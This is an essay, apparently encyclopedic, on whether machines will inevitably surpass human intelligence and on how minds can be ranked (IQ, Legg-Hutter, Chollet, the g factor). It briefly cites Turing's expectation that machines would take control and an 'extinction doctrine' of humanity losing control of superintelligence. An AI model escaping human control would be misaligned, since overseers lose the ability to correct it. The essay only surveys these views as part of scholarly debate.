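# Must machines become more intelligent than humans? The arguments for inevitability and the case for and against superiority as a goal

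## The claim, its history and what "inevitable" can mean

Machine superiority is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence (AI) will come to exceed human intelligence across the board, not only at single tasks such as chess or arithmetic. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed it since the early 1950s, for most of that time as speculation. It is now also a commercial goal, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) names Safe Superintelligence Inc., OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba among the companies that openly aim for it. Many people who build advanced AI, and many who fear it, also claim that machines will overtake humans whatever anyone thinks of the prospect.

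Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, require only that a system match or surpass human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks". El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, require that it can carry out any cognitive task a human can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Amadori and colleagues use the word both for a system that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain and for one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The second standard is higher, because a machine could outperform the best chemist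 but not all the world's chemists working together.

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are large neural networks. Companies train them first on huge quantities of text, code and images, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve. These systems use software tools for hours at a time to write programs or work on mathematical problems. They outperform most specialists at some tasks but fail at others that ordinary people find easy. Some of them arguably meet the looser definition of AGI already, but none meets the stricter one.

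### From Turing to Bostrom

People were extending curves until they shot upwards before computers existed. Fisher and Severini point to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, applied the idea to thinking machines in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) reproduces the passage in which he thought it probable that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He expected the machines to take control at some stage. Turing called the outstripping probable, not certain, and made it conditional on machine thinking having started. Much of the later history is about which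 writers kept these two qualifications.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He expected it to design still better machines, and he rated it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but forecasts made at somewhat better than even odds should be wrong fairly often. Good also opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a plea that makes sense only if people have some say over the timing.

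"We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, wrote in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He called this transition a singularity, a point beyond which the world would pass human understanding. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists this as the earliest printed use of the term it has found. Fisher and Severini regard the article as the first published assertion that this transition is inevitable. They also find it odd that Vinge was surer of the outcome than of any process that would lead there. He wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important".

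Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described several ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He was more careful than his reputation suggests, granting that "maybe it won't happen at all" and discussing Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds. He also considered the conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If any of these critics were right, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, with no runaway afterwards. But he argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competition would defeat any ban. His list of writings, *Miscellaneous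 nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk entitled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who went on to work at Google, dropped the remaining condition. He predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s, and he has called this "destiny". He bases the prediction on a law of accelerating returns, which he extends from microchips back to the Big Bang. Bostrom kept the claim conditional. In 2009 he wrote that it depended on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he considered likely but not guaranteed. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he took his dates from surveys of experts and concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century.

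Fisher and Severini base their classification on this contrast. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the transformation is certain, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is probable. Fisher and Severini's strong group also includes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2021 described the future as "unstoppable", and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI.

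Fisher and Severini also suspect that confidence in the weak view comes from the singularity literature. The experts in Bostrom's surveys had probably absorbed that literature, they argue, so their probability estimates reflected Kurzweil's certainty. Part of this complaint is solid. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run, and the response rate in the more recent survey was 31%. The rest is conjecture, since Fisher and Severini do not show that the respondents got their opinions from Vinge or Kurzweil. An opinion can also be correct regardless of its source.

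They also divide skeptics into weak and strong, but "strong" means something different for skeptics than for believers. Theodore Modis, their example of a weak skeptic, fits curves to history as Kurzweil does but expects the curves to flatten. In 2005 he used this method to estimate that internet use would settle at around 72%, but the American figure is now about 92%. A strong believer is certain that the transformation will come, while a strong skeptic such as Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, distrusts long-range technological forecasts altogether. Her distrust is a reason against confidence in either direction, so it doesn't support the view that machines will stay behind.

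### Four claims under one word

A person who calls an event inevitable may mean that they are sure it will happen or that nobody could stop it. An event can be practically certain and still preventable. Some restaurant in Paris will almost certainly serve lunch tomorrow, but the owners could all decide to stay shut. Danaher (2012), in *The Singularity*, uses the word to mean "unavoidable", a sense he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Fisher and Severini, by contrast, call people strong believers because of their certainty.

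At least four claims travel under the one word:

- Superiority is physically possible: no law of nature rules out a machine that outperforms humans across the board.
- Superiority is probable: it is more likely than not to arrive, preferably by a stated date.
- Superiority is conditionally inevitable: it will come if research continues and nothing prevents it.
- Superiority is unconditionally inevitable: it will come whatever people decide.

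Something can be possible without being probable. A stone pyramid twice the height of the Great Pyramid would break no law of physics, but nobody is going to build one. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite Gabor's law, which holds that everything technologically possible is eventually realised. If this law held, showing that something is possible would be enough to show that it will happen, but the pyramid is a counterexample. A defender of the law could answer that nobody profits from pyramids, whereas a superhuman machine would make its owner rich. That may be true, but the argument then depends on incentives, and the defender has to show that they are strong enough.

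Probability does not amount to conditional inevitability either. Suppose a drug enters its final clinical trial with a 60% chance of success. The company may finish the trial with ample money and a friendly regulator, and find that the drug does not work. AI research could also fail after decades of well-funded work with no interference. If the condition "nothing prevents it" excludes every cause of failure, including a method that does not work, conditional inevitability becomes the tautology that machines will overtake humans unless they don't. The claim has content only if its defender lists in advance what counts as prevention, such as a ban, a war or a decision to stop.

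The last distinction is between what will happen if nobody intervenes and what nobody can prevent. A kettle on a lit stove will boil if left alone, but anyone in the kitchen can turn off the gas.

The four claims also cannot be ordered so that each implies the next. Someone who expects an effective worldwide ban can accept that superiority is conditionally inevitable and still think it improbable. Such a person agrees with Vinge that the technology would lead to superiority if people let it run but, unlike him, expects people to stop it.

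Authors often defend a weaker claim than the one they announce. Under the heading of inevitability, Danaher openly argues only that if a technology is feasible and strategically advantageous, and people have an incentive to build it, it "probably will be created". He puts the probability that above-human AI will be created at roughly 0.75. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) are more cautious, writing only that humans "may" create human-level AI this century. In 1993, Vinge held that if nature permits above-human AI, it will be created whatever governments choose.

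It also matters what is supposed to be unavoidable. Danaher's inevitability thesis concerns an unfriendly AI, meaning one whose goals or actions conflict with human ones, and he distinguishes four positions on it. The bleakest is that nobody can avoid an unfriendly AI with the power to get its way. The second is that an unfriendly AI will come but people can contain it. The third, which he calls AI husbandry, is that people can steer research towards a friendly AI. Only in the fourth can people avoid creating any above-human AI, friendly or not. Much of the dispute about safety is among the first three positions, and participants can argue about those for years without asking whether people have to create above-human AI at all.

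### Required steps and alternative routes

Two people can agree about every component of a forecast and still disagree about the total, because they put the components together differently. Critics of inevitability tend to see a chain of steps, all of which must hold. Fisher and Severini reason this way. To justify the belief that AGI is on the horizon, they write, one must argue that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that people could identify it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology keeps progressing exponentially. Give each of these four requirements a 90% chance, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then

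0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561,

or about 66%. A person who feels confident at every step should be only moderately confident of the conclusion. Ten such steps would bring the figure down to 35%. To be 99% sure of a conclusion that needs four steps, one has to be about 99.75% sure of each.

The arithmetic is sound but easy to abuse, since anyone can lower the overall probability by adding requirements. Two of the four here look dispensable. Exponential progress may be necessary for machines to overtake humans soon, but steady progress can also close a finite gap. And a machine could surpass people without anyone being able to certify it. Without those two requirements, the same 90% figures give 81%. A subtler error is to estimate the probability of each requirement in isolation, when the calculation needs its probability *given the earlier ones*. If the requirements tend to be met together,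 multiplying the isolated estimates gives an overall probability that is too low.

Believers more often picture several routes, any one of which is enough. Vinge listed four: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success. All three must fail for the outcome not to happen, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

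1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875,

or 87.5%, although no single route is better than a coin toss.

This result depends heavily on the routes being independent, and Vinge's are not. He noted that his first three depend in large part on better computer hardware. Suppose the hardware has a 60% chance of arriving and, if it does, each of three routes has a five-in-six chance of working. Each route alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 87.5% to just under 60%. Adding routes that share a requirement can never raise the total above the chance that the requirement is met. Vinge was also counting ways to reach superhuman intelligence of any kind. Interfaces and biology would produce better humans, so they do not belong in a count of ways machines might overtake us.

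More time raises the chance of success, as additional routes do. If each year brought an independent 1% chance of success, the chance would be about 63% over a century and above 99.99% over a thousand years. Danaher holds that the date hardly matters to whether the subject deserves attention, which is fair, but it matters a great deal to whether success is "inevitable", because a forecast without a date allows an unlimited number of years. Even with unlimited time, the calculation assumes that research continues every year and that the chance never falls to zero.

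Most realistic cases combine the two structures. Superiority has to be possible, research has to continue, and at least one method has to work. If the first two requirements each have a 90% probability and the methods are the three independent routes described earlier, the overall probability is about 71%. Nobody has measured these inputs, which only illustrate how much the structure alone can change the answer.

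### Three questions

Strong believers in inevitability hold that machines will surpass human intelligence whatever people decide. Others think this is likely but that governments and companies could still prevent it. Skeptics either expect progress to level off first or deny that anyone can forecast so far ahead.

Researchers disagree about whether "more intelligent than humans" refers to a position on a single scale. Some treat general intelligence as one quantity, of which a machine can have more than a person. Others don't use a scale and ask whether machines are at least as good as people at every task and better at some. Critics reply that abilities are too varied to rank, so the phrase means little until someone names the tasks.

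Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Experts disagree about what pursuing superiority would achieve, and Amadori and colleagues sort their views into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine is that the first builder of sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine is that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose its power. The replacement doctrine is that machines will take over much human work without overturning civilisation. Critics of superiority as a goal argue that systems built to meet stated needs could bring most of the hoped-for benefits without outperforming humans at everything.

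## What it takes to rank minds on one scale

Anyone who claims that machines will be more intelligent than humans assumes some way to rank them. The kind of scale used determines how much the claim can mean. Psychologists usually classify scales by a scheme that the American psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The standard example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Mineralogists scratch one mineral with another and give the higher number to whichever leaves the mark. The steps are unequal. In laboratory measurements, diamond is roughly four times as hard as corundum (9), which is only about twice as hard as topaz (8). Mineralogists could replace the ten numbers with any other rising series without losing information.

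On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero is a convention. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the same two days are 68°F and 50°F. "Twice" has meaning only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank in any unit.

An IQ score is closer to a rank than a quantity. Test makers give their questions to a large sample of people and convert each raw score into a position within that sample. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 means that about 98% of people score lower. The scale has no true zero, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. The number of people being ranked also limits how high scores can go. The top scorer among eight billion people would have an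 IQ of about 195, and an IQ of 1,000 would require a population far larger than any that has ever lived.

### Michell's complaint

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argues that psychologists built procedures for measuring mental abilities without ever establishing that those abilities are quantities. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he says that measurement requires both showing that an attribute is a quantity and building procedures to estimate how much of it there is.

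Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, puts much of the blame on Stevens, who defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Under that definition, numbering the houses on a street counts as measuring them. Michell thinks psychologists accepted it because they wanted the standing of physicists and the research grants that came with it. He had already called psychometrics, the study of mental testing, a pathological science in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), meaning that its practitioners accept a hypothesis without testing it and then ignore that they have not tested it.

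Michell favours a test based on additive conjoint measurement. Suppose that a person's chance of answering a question correctly rises with the sum of two quantities, the person's ability and the question's easiness. If Ann does at least as well on question Y as Ben does on question X, and Ben does at least as well on question Z as Cal does on Y, then Ann must do at least as well on Z as Cal does on X, because Ben's ability and Y's easiness cancel when the two inequalities are added. If Ann does worse, no two quantities that add together could have produced the results.

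In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) concede that classical test theory does not test whether ability is a quantity. The theory defines a person's "true score" as the average over endless imaginary repetitions of a test, and no result could contradict such a definition. They reject the same charge against item response models, which are central to current psychometrics. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Researchers routinely compare such models with data and often reject them. A good fit supports the assumption of quantity only in combination with other assumptions, but Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that scientists in every field test hypotheses together.

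In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), Michell answered that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models. His 2008 article gives a stronger answer, that test builders start with a large pool of questions and discard those that don't fit the model, so the remaining questions fit partly because they were selected to. This makes the evidence that abilities are quantities weaker than the widespread use of test scores suggests, but it doesn't show that they aren't quantities. Even a scale that fitted people perfectly might not fit machines, because questions that are hard for people may be easy for machines.

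### Dominance and weighted indices

One way to compare two minds across many tasks is to combine their scores into a single number with chosen weights, which gives a weighted index. Another is to ask whether one of them is at least as good at every task and better at some, which is dominance. Suppose a machine and a human take three tests, each marked out of 100:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
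|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 70 | 20 | 61.7 | 80 |
| Human | 60 | 65 | 80 | 68.3 | 63.5 |

The human scores higher with equal weights, and the machine scores higher with the unequal ones. The result depends mostly on the weight given to task C. If C counts for more than about 37% of the total, the human wins however one divides the rest. If it counts for less than about 7.7%, the machine wins. Between these limits, the winner also depends on how one splits the remaining weight between A and B. No fact about the two minds settles how much C should count. An employer who never needs C done can reasonably ignore it, but only because of the employer's own needs.

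An index also requires more of each test than dominance does. Suppose the examiners replace test C with a harder one, on which the machine scores 15 and the human 45. The human is still better at C, yet the machine now wins with equal weights, 60 to 56.7. Dominance needs only an ordinal scale on each task, so the new test doesn't change its result. But dominance often gives no ranking, as in this case, where each side is better at something.

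The choice of weights would matter less if abilities rose together. In people they tend to, and psychologists summarise this pattern as the general factor, or g. For AI systems, the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to get the weights from mathematics instead of from anyone's interests. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this sentence into a formula:

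Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
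- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program runs on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth.

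The total, Υ (upsilon), is therefore a weighted index over infinitely many tasks. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but test makers would mark that answer wrong. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that make the simpler guess score well on average.

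Legg and Hutter claim that their measure of intelligence allows direct comparisons between agents "on a single scale". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter do not know how high a human would score, but they note that human brains are suited to signals from human senses, so people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

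Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights are also disputable. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, although almost all environments take more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

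The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so changing the machine changes the weights. It can also change which of two agents ranks higher, as Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Switching between any two given machines can change a program's length by only a limited number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits can multiply a weight by about a million.

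Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far the choice of reference machine can move the ranking. For any policy a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", they construct a reference machine that gives great weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives no reward ever again once the agent does anything else. On this machine, the idle agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They can also choose a machine that gives a score close to zero to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same machine. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

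These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Two sensible machines might agree about most pairs of agents, but nobody has found a principled test of which machines are sensible. One researcher tried to weight machines by how briefly the others can simulate them, but the mathematics has no stable solution. Until someone finds a better test, Legg and Hutter's measure avoids an arbitrary choice of weights only by relying on an arbitrary choice of machine.

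### Chollet's efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks we shouldn't look for a single absolute scale of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither they nor their designers knew in advance, the system that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent one.

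Skill by itself is weak evidence of intelligence, in his view, because developers can produce it with enough training data. Given unlimited examples, a program could master any video game by looking up the most similar past situation and copying the recorded response. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2 games, in a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Five beat top human players, but when OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

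Chollet therefore corrects skill for what the system knew at the start, how much relevant new information it received in training, and how far the final test departs from that training. He expresses all three through program length. For the departure from training, he takes the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. He then asks how much of an adequate solution to the final test someone starting with that program would still need to write, as a fraction of the whole solution. The fraction is 0 if the training program already works on the test and close to 1 if it is almost no help. Like Legg and Hutter's K, these lengths cannot be computed exactly.

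Ranking minds by efficiency can reverse their ranking by performance. Suppose a machine scores 95 after a million practice problems and a human scores 60 after ten. The machine performs better, but by Chollet's definition the human is probably more intelligent. Legg and Hutter reject part of this approach. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. Their objection applies to computing power rather than data, and they note that agents that learn quickly from few observations also score higher on their own measure.

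*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though efficient learning is surely one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a machine might do well on ARC-AGI, the series of puzzle benchmarks that Chollet started, through an aptitude for that class of puzzle rather than through general intelligence.

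Chollet acknowledges that his definition also depends on a choice of weights. It assigns a value to each level of skill at each task, and he calls these values a subjective frame of reference. To assess human-like intelligence, one gives high values to tasks that matter to people and none to the rest. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and throw well too, so trainers can sensibly speak of general fitness, but even the fittest athlete could not survive on Venus. He still allows for superhuman machines. In his view, a system would have intelligence beyond ours if it learned more efficiently than people over the same tasks or covered a broader range.

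### Which humans?

Whether machines have surpassed humans depends on whether they are compared with the average person, the best expert or humanity as a whole. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes Chollet's standard as an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar puzzle. OpenAI chose champions as the standard for Five, its Dota 2 system. Machines may surpass average people decades before they surpass experts, so two forecasters can give different dates even if they disagree only about which humans to use for comparison.

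The average person is a low standard for specialist work, since most people cannot prove a theorem or diagnose a rare disease. Matching the best expert at every task is a much higher standard, and no human meets it, because the best surgeon, the best translator and the best number theorist are different people. A machine could therefore be more capable overall than any individual and still do worse than the relevant specialist at most tasks.

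People also work together, and Chollet notes that pooling them over time, or giving them external tools, makes them more general, though he considers the gain incremental. He also observes that companies, markets and science as an institution fit common definitions of intelligence, though few people would call them intelligent. To surpass science, a machine would have to outperform laboratories, libraries and many thousands of researchers who correct one another's mistakes.

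A collective standard is unfair to the machine if it has no limits. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a spoof dated 1 April, mocks such standards by "proving" that machines can never be larger than humans. One proof is that people can always stand on each other's shoulders. Another is that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together. The second argument is even weaker for intelligence than for size, because adding a person to a machine does not always help. A weak chess player who overrules a strong program makes the pair play worse. A claim of superiority is meaningful if it compares the machine with people using the tools they would have had without it. If those people may also use the machine, and know when not to overrule it, the machine can at best match them.

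### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly (2017), a technology writer and co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, sets out five "heresies". The first is that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He objects to Bostrom's picture of intelligence as a line from small animals up to geniuses and beyond. If there were such a line, he argues, zoologists should be able to place an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla in order along it, but they can't. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other respects. Machines are similarly uneven, since a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and is useless for anything else.

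Kelly is right that animals cannot be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, but his conclusion does not follow. Garfinkel and colleagues parody the same inference in a mock proof that machines cannot be larger than humans. They write that a person who speaks of "human-level largeness" might mean height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Since there are infinitely many measures, the mock proof goes, any machine must be larger than humans on some and smaller on others, so the prediction that machines will become larger than humans is too ill-defined to be true or false. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed humans "in narrow dimensions". But a container ship is taller, wider, longer and heavier than any person, so it is clearly larger even though size can be measured in many ways.

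Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that one mind can be ranked above another without a single scale if it is better in every dimension, a relation called dominance. His example is playing center field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting with power. Felten has no single scale for these skills, but he knows that every major league center fielder is vastly better than he is because each one beats him at all of them. On this view, machines would overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, and there need not be a moment when the two are equal.

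Kelly's own essay supports Felten here. Kelly predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". In other words, no machine will dominate humans. That prediction could turn out to be false, so the idea of a machine dominating humans must be meaningful. Kelly argues from engineering that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose system will lose to specialised ones. Even if that is right, a machine could surpass humans without beating specialised machines, and Kelly himself insists that evolution did not make our minds general-purpose either.

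Neither the ship nor the center fielder shows that machines *will* dominate humans. Large objects tend to be large in most respects, and professional athletes have been selected for all the skills in question. A commenter on Felten's post raised a better objection, asking whether people know the components of intelligence as they know the component skills of center field. Dominance does need a list of tasks, and the list cannot include everything. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all the environments a computer could simulate. For any agent and rival, one can construct an environment that rewards the agent forever and gives the rival nothing from the point where their actions first differ. The remedy is to restrict the list to tasks that somebody cares about, as Chollet does.

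Strict dominance is also fragile. A machine that beats people at 999 tasks out of 1,000 but loses at the last doesn't dominate them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem by requiring superiority in "virtually all domains of interest". That exception is sensible, but someone still has to do some weighting to decide which defeats are too unimportant to count. His requirement that the machine *greatly* exceed humans adds less difficulty than one might expect, because each task can have its own measure, such as the error rate of a diagnosis or the length of a proof search, and nobody needs to convert one into another.

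A statement such as "1,000 times smarter than a human" needs a ratio scale of intelligence, and nobody has supplied one. IQ has no zero. Legg and Hutter's measure has one, but every score lies between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter mention a version that gives an agent acting at random a score of 1/2, so no agent could be even twice as intelligent as a random one. A defender of such statements could move the zero up to the random agent's score, but that would change all the ratios, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does.

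The Rasch model looks more promising, but it fails on uneven profiles. Where it fits, one person's odds of success are the same multiple of another's on every question, so "1,000 times the odds" has a clear meaning. No single multiple fits the three-task example. If the scores are percentages of problems solved, the machine's odds on task A are 19 to 1 and the human's are 1.5 to 1, so the machine's are about 13 times as good. The machine's odds are 1.3 times the human's on task B and one sixteenth of the human's on task C.

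The lack of a scale is also a problem for skeptics. Kelly writes that AI systems are not getting "twice as smart every 3 years" and that their intelligence is "clearly not increasing exponentially". But he also reports that the experts he asked agreed that there are no metrics for intelligence, and if they are right, he cannot know how fast it is growing.

People who talk in such multiples may be thinking of speed or of the number of copies running at once. Both have a true zero, so a machine can be 1,000 times as fast as a person. But neither is the same as intelligence. A chess program that picks its moves at random will still lose if it runs 1,000 times faster.

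## Whether abilities in fact rise together

The more strongly abilities rise together, the less it matters how an index weights them. They tend to rise together in people, but researchers disagree about why and about how far this extends to other animals and AI systems.

### People

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published an analysis of schoolchildren's abilities. At one preparatory school he compared the boys' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their skill at telling musical pitches apart. Every pair correlated positively. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in an exact straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.40, for music and pitch, to 0.83, for classics and French. Spearman proposed that every task draws on one general ability, g, plus something specific to the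 task.

Psychologists have reproduced the positive correlations many times. In a typical set of mental tests, g accounts for roughly 40 to 50% of the differences between people's scores. The cause of the correlations is much less certain. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, an essay in defence of g, quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's argument that positive correlations alone guarantee an apparent general factor. Shalizi is right about the mathematics. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, the leading component will account for 37% of the variance, whatever produced the correlations. He also claims that the correlations are positive because test makers design tests that way, which the essay disputes. Spearman's data also count against that claim, since nobody designed classics and music lessons to correlate.

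The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. A child who reads well meets more new words, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. For two abilities, the growth of the first is

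dx₁/dt = a·x₁·(1 − x₁/K₁) + a·m·x₁·x₂/K₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the current levels of the two abilities, a is the speed of growth, K₁ is the level the first would reach alone, and m is the strength of the help it gets from the second. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂. The second ability follows the same rule, so solving the two equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + m·K₂)/(1 − m²). Each final level therefore depends on both K₁ and K₂. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated and vary equally from child to child, the final levels correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). When m is 0.2, the correlation is 0.38, which is reasonably high for two mental tests.

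If one resource limits every ability, giving a machine more of it should improve all its abilities. But if abilities rise together only because they help one another, a machine in which they don't could be very good at one task and very bad at another. Correlations between adults' test scores can't show which explanation is right, because both predict them.

### Other animals

Researchers have looked for a general factor both within and across species. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found a factor that accounted for 38% of the variance. Even with five unrelated tests, the leading component would account for at least 20%, and 38% corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.2. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in non-human animals. The average was 0.185, which they considered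 relatively weak support for general intelligence.

The results across species look stronger. In 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea of a general scale, citing work on rats, primates and birds as confirming that "chimpanzees really are smarter than mice or ants". He added that general ability may be a simple function of the number of neurons. One of his sources is a 2011 analysis in which Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 primate species on behaviours such as tool use, innovation and social learning. A single component accounted for about 65% of the variance.

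But Reader and colleagues counted how often researchers had reported each behaviour in the scientific literature, rather than testing the animals themselves, and corrected for how much people had studied each species. That correction is unlikely to be perfect, and scientists who expect chimpanzees to be clever may look harder for clever behaviour. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues, whom Alexander also cites, tested 567 animals from 36 species and found that absolute brain volume best predicted success, which fits Alexander's suggestion about neurons. However, both of their tasks measured self-control, so the results cannot show that memory or social learning rises along with it.

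A more basic weakness of cross-species tests is that an animal can fail because it doesn't care about the reward, can't see the apparatus well or has no hands. The evidence supports only a loose tendency for some species to do better than others on many of the tasks people set them, which is not enough to rank a parrot against a gorilla.

### How researchers look for a general factor in AI

Researchers studying AI systems start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They calculate the correlation between every pair of columns and look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would reproduce those correlations. Each benchmark has a "loading" on each factor. When there is only one factor, the loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor, and its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor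 accounts for. If every loading were 0.87, the factor would account for about 75% of the total variance. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which means running the same procedure on random numbers and keeping only the factors that account for more variance than chance would produce.

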